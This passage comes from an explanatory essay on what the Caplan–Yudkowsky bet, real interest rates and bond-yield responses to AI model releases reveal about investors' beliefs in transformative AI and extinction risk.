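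So the bet doesn't reveal Yudkowsky's probability. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky wrote into the terms, half in jest, that he was also trying to use this record to save the world. And a hundred dollars is too little to make either of them think much harder about the question.

Caplan wins the bet if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth, even if they are a few thousand powerless survivors of an AI takeover. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an obedient AI to end the world. A win in 2030 would favour a forecast of nearly zero over one of 35% by a factor of about 1.5. Caplan has since made the same bet with Greg Colburn, and says nobody else tried to make it with him in between.

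### What interest rates imply

The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet is in effect a loan at 5.5% interest, and a lender who thinks the borrower may not be around to repay will ask for a higher rate. If investors in general expected the world to end soon, interest rates should therefore be high everywhere. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to look for investors' beliefs about AI, first on the Effective Altruism Forum and then in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

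r = ρ + σg.

Here ρ is how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, g is the economy's growth rate, and σ measures how much people want to keep their spending even over time. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in ten years, and none if they expect to be dead. In both cases lenders become scarce and r rises.

With ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and growth of 2% a year, the formula gives a real rate of 3%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, it would give 31%. The real rate on thirty-year American government debt was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, and real rates had never passed 5% in the data Chow and colleagues used. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. If investors were badly wrong, anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise.

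The argument is much weaker against a 10% chance than against certainty. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance of ten years of explosive growth and a 90% chance of ordinary growth. A bond that pays $1 in ten years is worth about 74 cents today if growth is ordinary, but less than 5 cents if it is explosive, because people would be so rich that an extra dollar would hardly matter. The average is 67 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 4.0%. A 10% chance of extinction within the ten years gives a rate of about 4.1%. Either possibility adds only about one percentage point to the original 3%. Ten-year real rates in the United States rose by more than two and a half points during 2022, so a one-point change would be hard to attribute to AI. Low rates are good evidence that investors didn't share Williams's 70% within three years, but poor evidence about whether they shared Hubinger's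 10%.

One reader also objected that people who expect doom don't go on a spending spree, because they would be ruined if the world survived and because it makes more sense to plan for the futures in which their plans matter. Chow and colleagues, however, have some evidence that people who expect shorter lives invest less. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But those people had strong evidence about their own deaths, and few investors think they have such strong evidence about AI.

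Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that some kinds of economic growth could leave rates low. For example, if AI leads to life-extending treatments that nobody can buy yet, people may want to save for them even though they expect to be richer. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, using a model in which richer households end up controlling more of the AI labour. In the model, households compete for wealth before the technology arrives, which raises rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

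Traders who expect extinction also have little incentive to correct the market. Someone who bets on higher interest rates because he thinks everyone will die in 2035 benefits only if other investors come to agree with him early enough for him to spend the profit.

Later data are harder to reconcile with the simple formula. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined American bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. If the releases made investors expect faster growth or more danger, yields should have risen. They fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for AGI earlier. An earlier version, with 17 releases, found the same pattern, and the result held without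 the most influential releases.

In their basic model, the average release either lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. The second reading is hard to accept literally. Thirty reductions of that size add up to nearly three points, so unless other news kept raising that chance between releases, investors must have started with a yearly chance of about 3%. By the formula above, that alone would have kept real rates at 3% or higher, but the ten-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

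Andrews and Farboodi discuss several reasons yields might fall even as investors become more hopeful about AI. Gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy people, who save much of their income and buy safe bonds with it. Or, as Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, investors may expect AI to improve the government's finances, which would make its debt safer. The kind of model also seems to matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't show which explanation is right. The yield movements suggest that investors take AI seriously, but they don't show whether investors fear it.
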